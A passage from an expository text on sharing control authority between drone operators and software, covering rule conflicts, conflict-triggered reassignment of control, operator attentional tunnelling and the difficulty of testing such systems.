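| Agent and procedures | The drone's software plans a route through a closed zone |
| Procedures and procedures | One rule requires landing on the spot and another forbids it |

Comparing rules before a flight mainly finds conflicts in the last row. The other conflicts depend on what the operator, the vehicle and everyone else are doing at the time, so software has to look for them during the mission. This is the strongest reason to combine authority sharing with a rule set, even a complete and consistent one.

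*Authority management in human-robot systems*, a later paper by Mercier and colleagues, describes a controller built on a graph of these resources and their dependencies. It defines each party's authority over a resource relative to the other's. When both try to control the same resource, the controller can reassign it. Their first experiment suggests that such conflicts are a suitable trigger for reassigning authority. A second shows that the system can respond by influencing the human operator's behaviour instead of changing the machine's.

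Influencing the operator matters because people do not always notice that they are in a conflict. Tessier and Dehais (2012), in *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems*, report an experiment at the French aerospace institute ISAE in which a conflict over authority made the operator persist with the current course of action and focus too narrowly on it. An operator determined to reach the clinic might keep steering towards it and overlook a battery warning, and adding another warning to the same screen may not help.

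Authority sharing is more flexible than a fixed rule set, but its behaviour is harder to predict. If the operator and the drone share six resources and either can hold each one, there are 2⁶ = 64 ways to divide them, not counting the order in which control changes hands. A tester would have to consider these as well as the 32 situations in the example. The operator also has to know at all times who controls what, which is hardest during conflicts that narrow the operator's attention.

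An operator can limit this uncertainty by writing rules for how control is shared. The controller might be allowed to reassign the camera or the choice of route, but required to announce any change in who is flying the drone. R2 would stay outside this arrangement, so neither the operator nor the software could weaken the protection of people below to settle a dispute over control.
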